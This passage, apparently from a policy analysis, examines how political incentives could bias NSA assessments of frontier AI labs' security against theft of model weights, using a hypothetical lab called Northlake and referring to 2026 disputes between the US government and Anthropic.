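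The labs aren't neutral either. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that they have good reasons to raise alarms about their models but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities". A lab that exaggerates its model's danger may attract investors, but it also gives officials a reason to control the model. Horowitz concludes that the government needs the capacity to evaluate models itself. The labs' incentives also justify an outside check on their security, though not necessarily by the NSA.

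### How a wish to protect American AI could bias a report

Suppose NSA assessors find that 40 Northlake engineers can each copy Heron's weights without a second person's approval. Their report could accurately say either "Access is limited to a small group of trusted staff, and the lab should consider further controls" or "Any one of 40 people could hand the country's best model to China."

An official who wanted Northlake to succeed would have reasons to prefer the first version. Northlake may be preparing to go public or trying to persuade an ally to buy American AI instead of Chinese AI. If a harsh report leaked, investors and foreign customers might leave. The official could also tell himself that publicizing the weakness would only help Beijing.

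The second version would suit an official who wanted more control over the labs. The official could use it to demand security clearances, a longer review before release or a move of the weights to a government building. In the encryption dispute, officials worried about the labs' research partly because they feared Chinese theft. If the NSA also graded the labs' defenses, it would be judging how well founded that fear was, and a bad grade would strengthen its case for restrictions.

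The events of 2026 partly support both worries. On December 5 the administration and the two labs coordinated their statements to calm the public, and an unnamed US official told Caputo and colleagues that "the world is not ending". This may well have been accurate, but the public could not check it independently. Agreement between the labs and the government was weak evidence, because both wanted to avoid a panic. In the Pentagon dispute, by contrast, a judge found that officials had called a company a security risk in order to punish it.

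One official is now responsible for much of both promoting and overseeing the labs. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and leads the president's task force on super intelligence. In a December 5 statement, Clayton called cooperation between the labs and the government "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". Commercial leadership and national security could conflict if the NSA reported that a leading lab's defenses were poor, at least until the lab fixed the problem.

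These two biases would not reliably cancel out, because the direction of an assessor's bias probably depends on the lab's standing with the administration. Anthropic's standing changed several times in 2026. The Pentagon labeled it a risk in March, the Commerce Department restricted its newest models in June and lifted the restrictions within three weeks, and in December the White House was sharing a statement from Anthropic on social media. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic's defenses against theft changed nearly as much. An assessor who was sensitive to politics could have rated the security of the same network differently in March and December.

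A lab could make such a bias easier to spot by asking for the evidence behind each rating. Northlake's engineers can check whether 40 people have access to the weights, and they can repeat an attack if the assessors describe the steps. They can't check an overall rating of "moderate" or "severe" in the same way, and officials may read only the rating.
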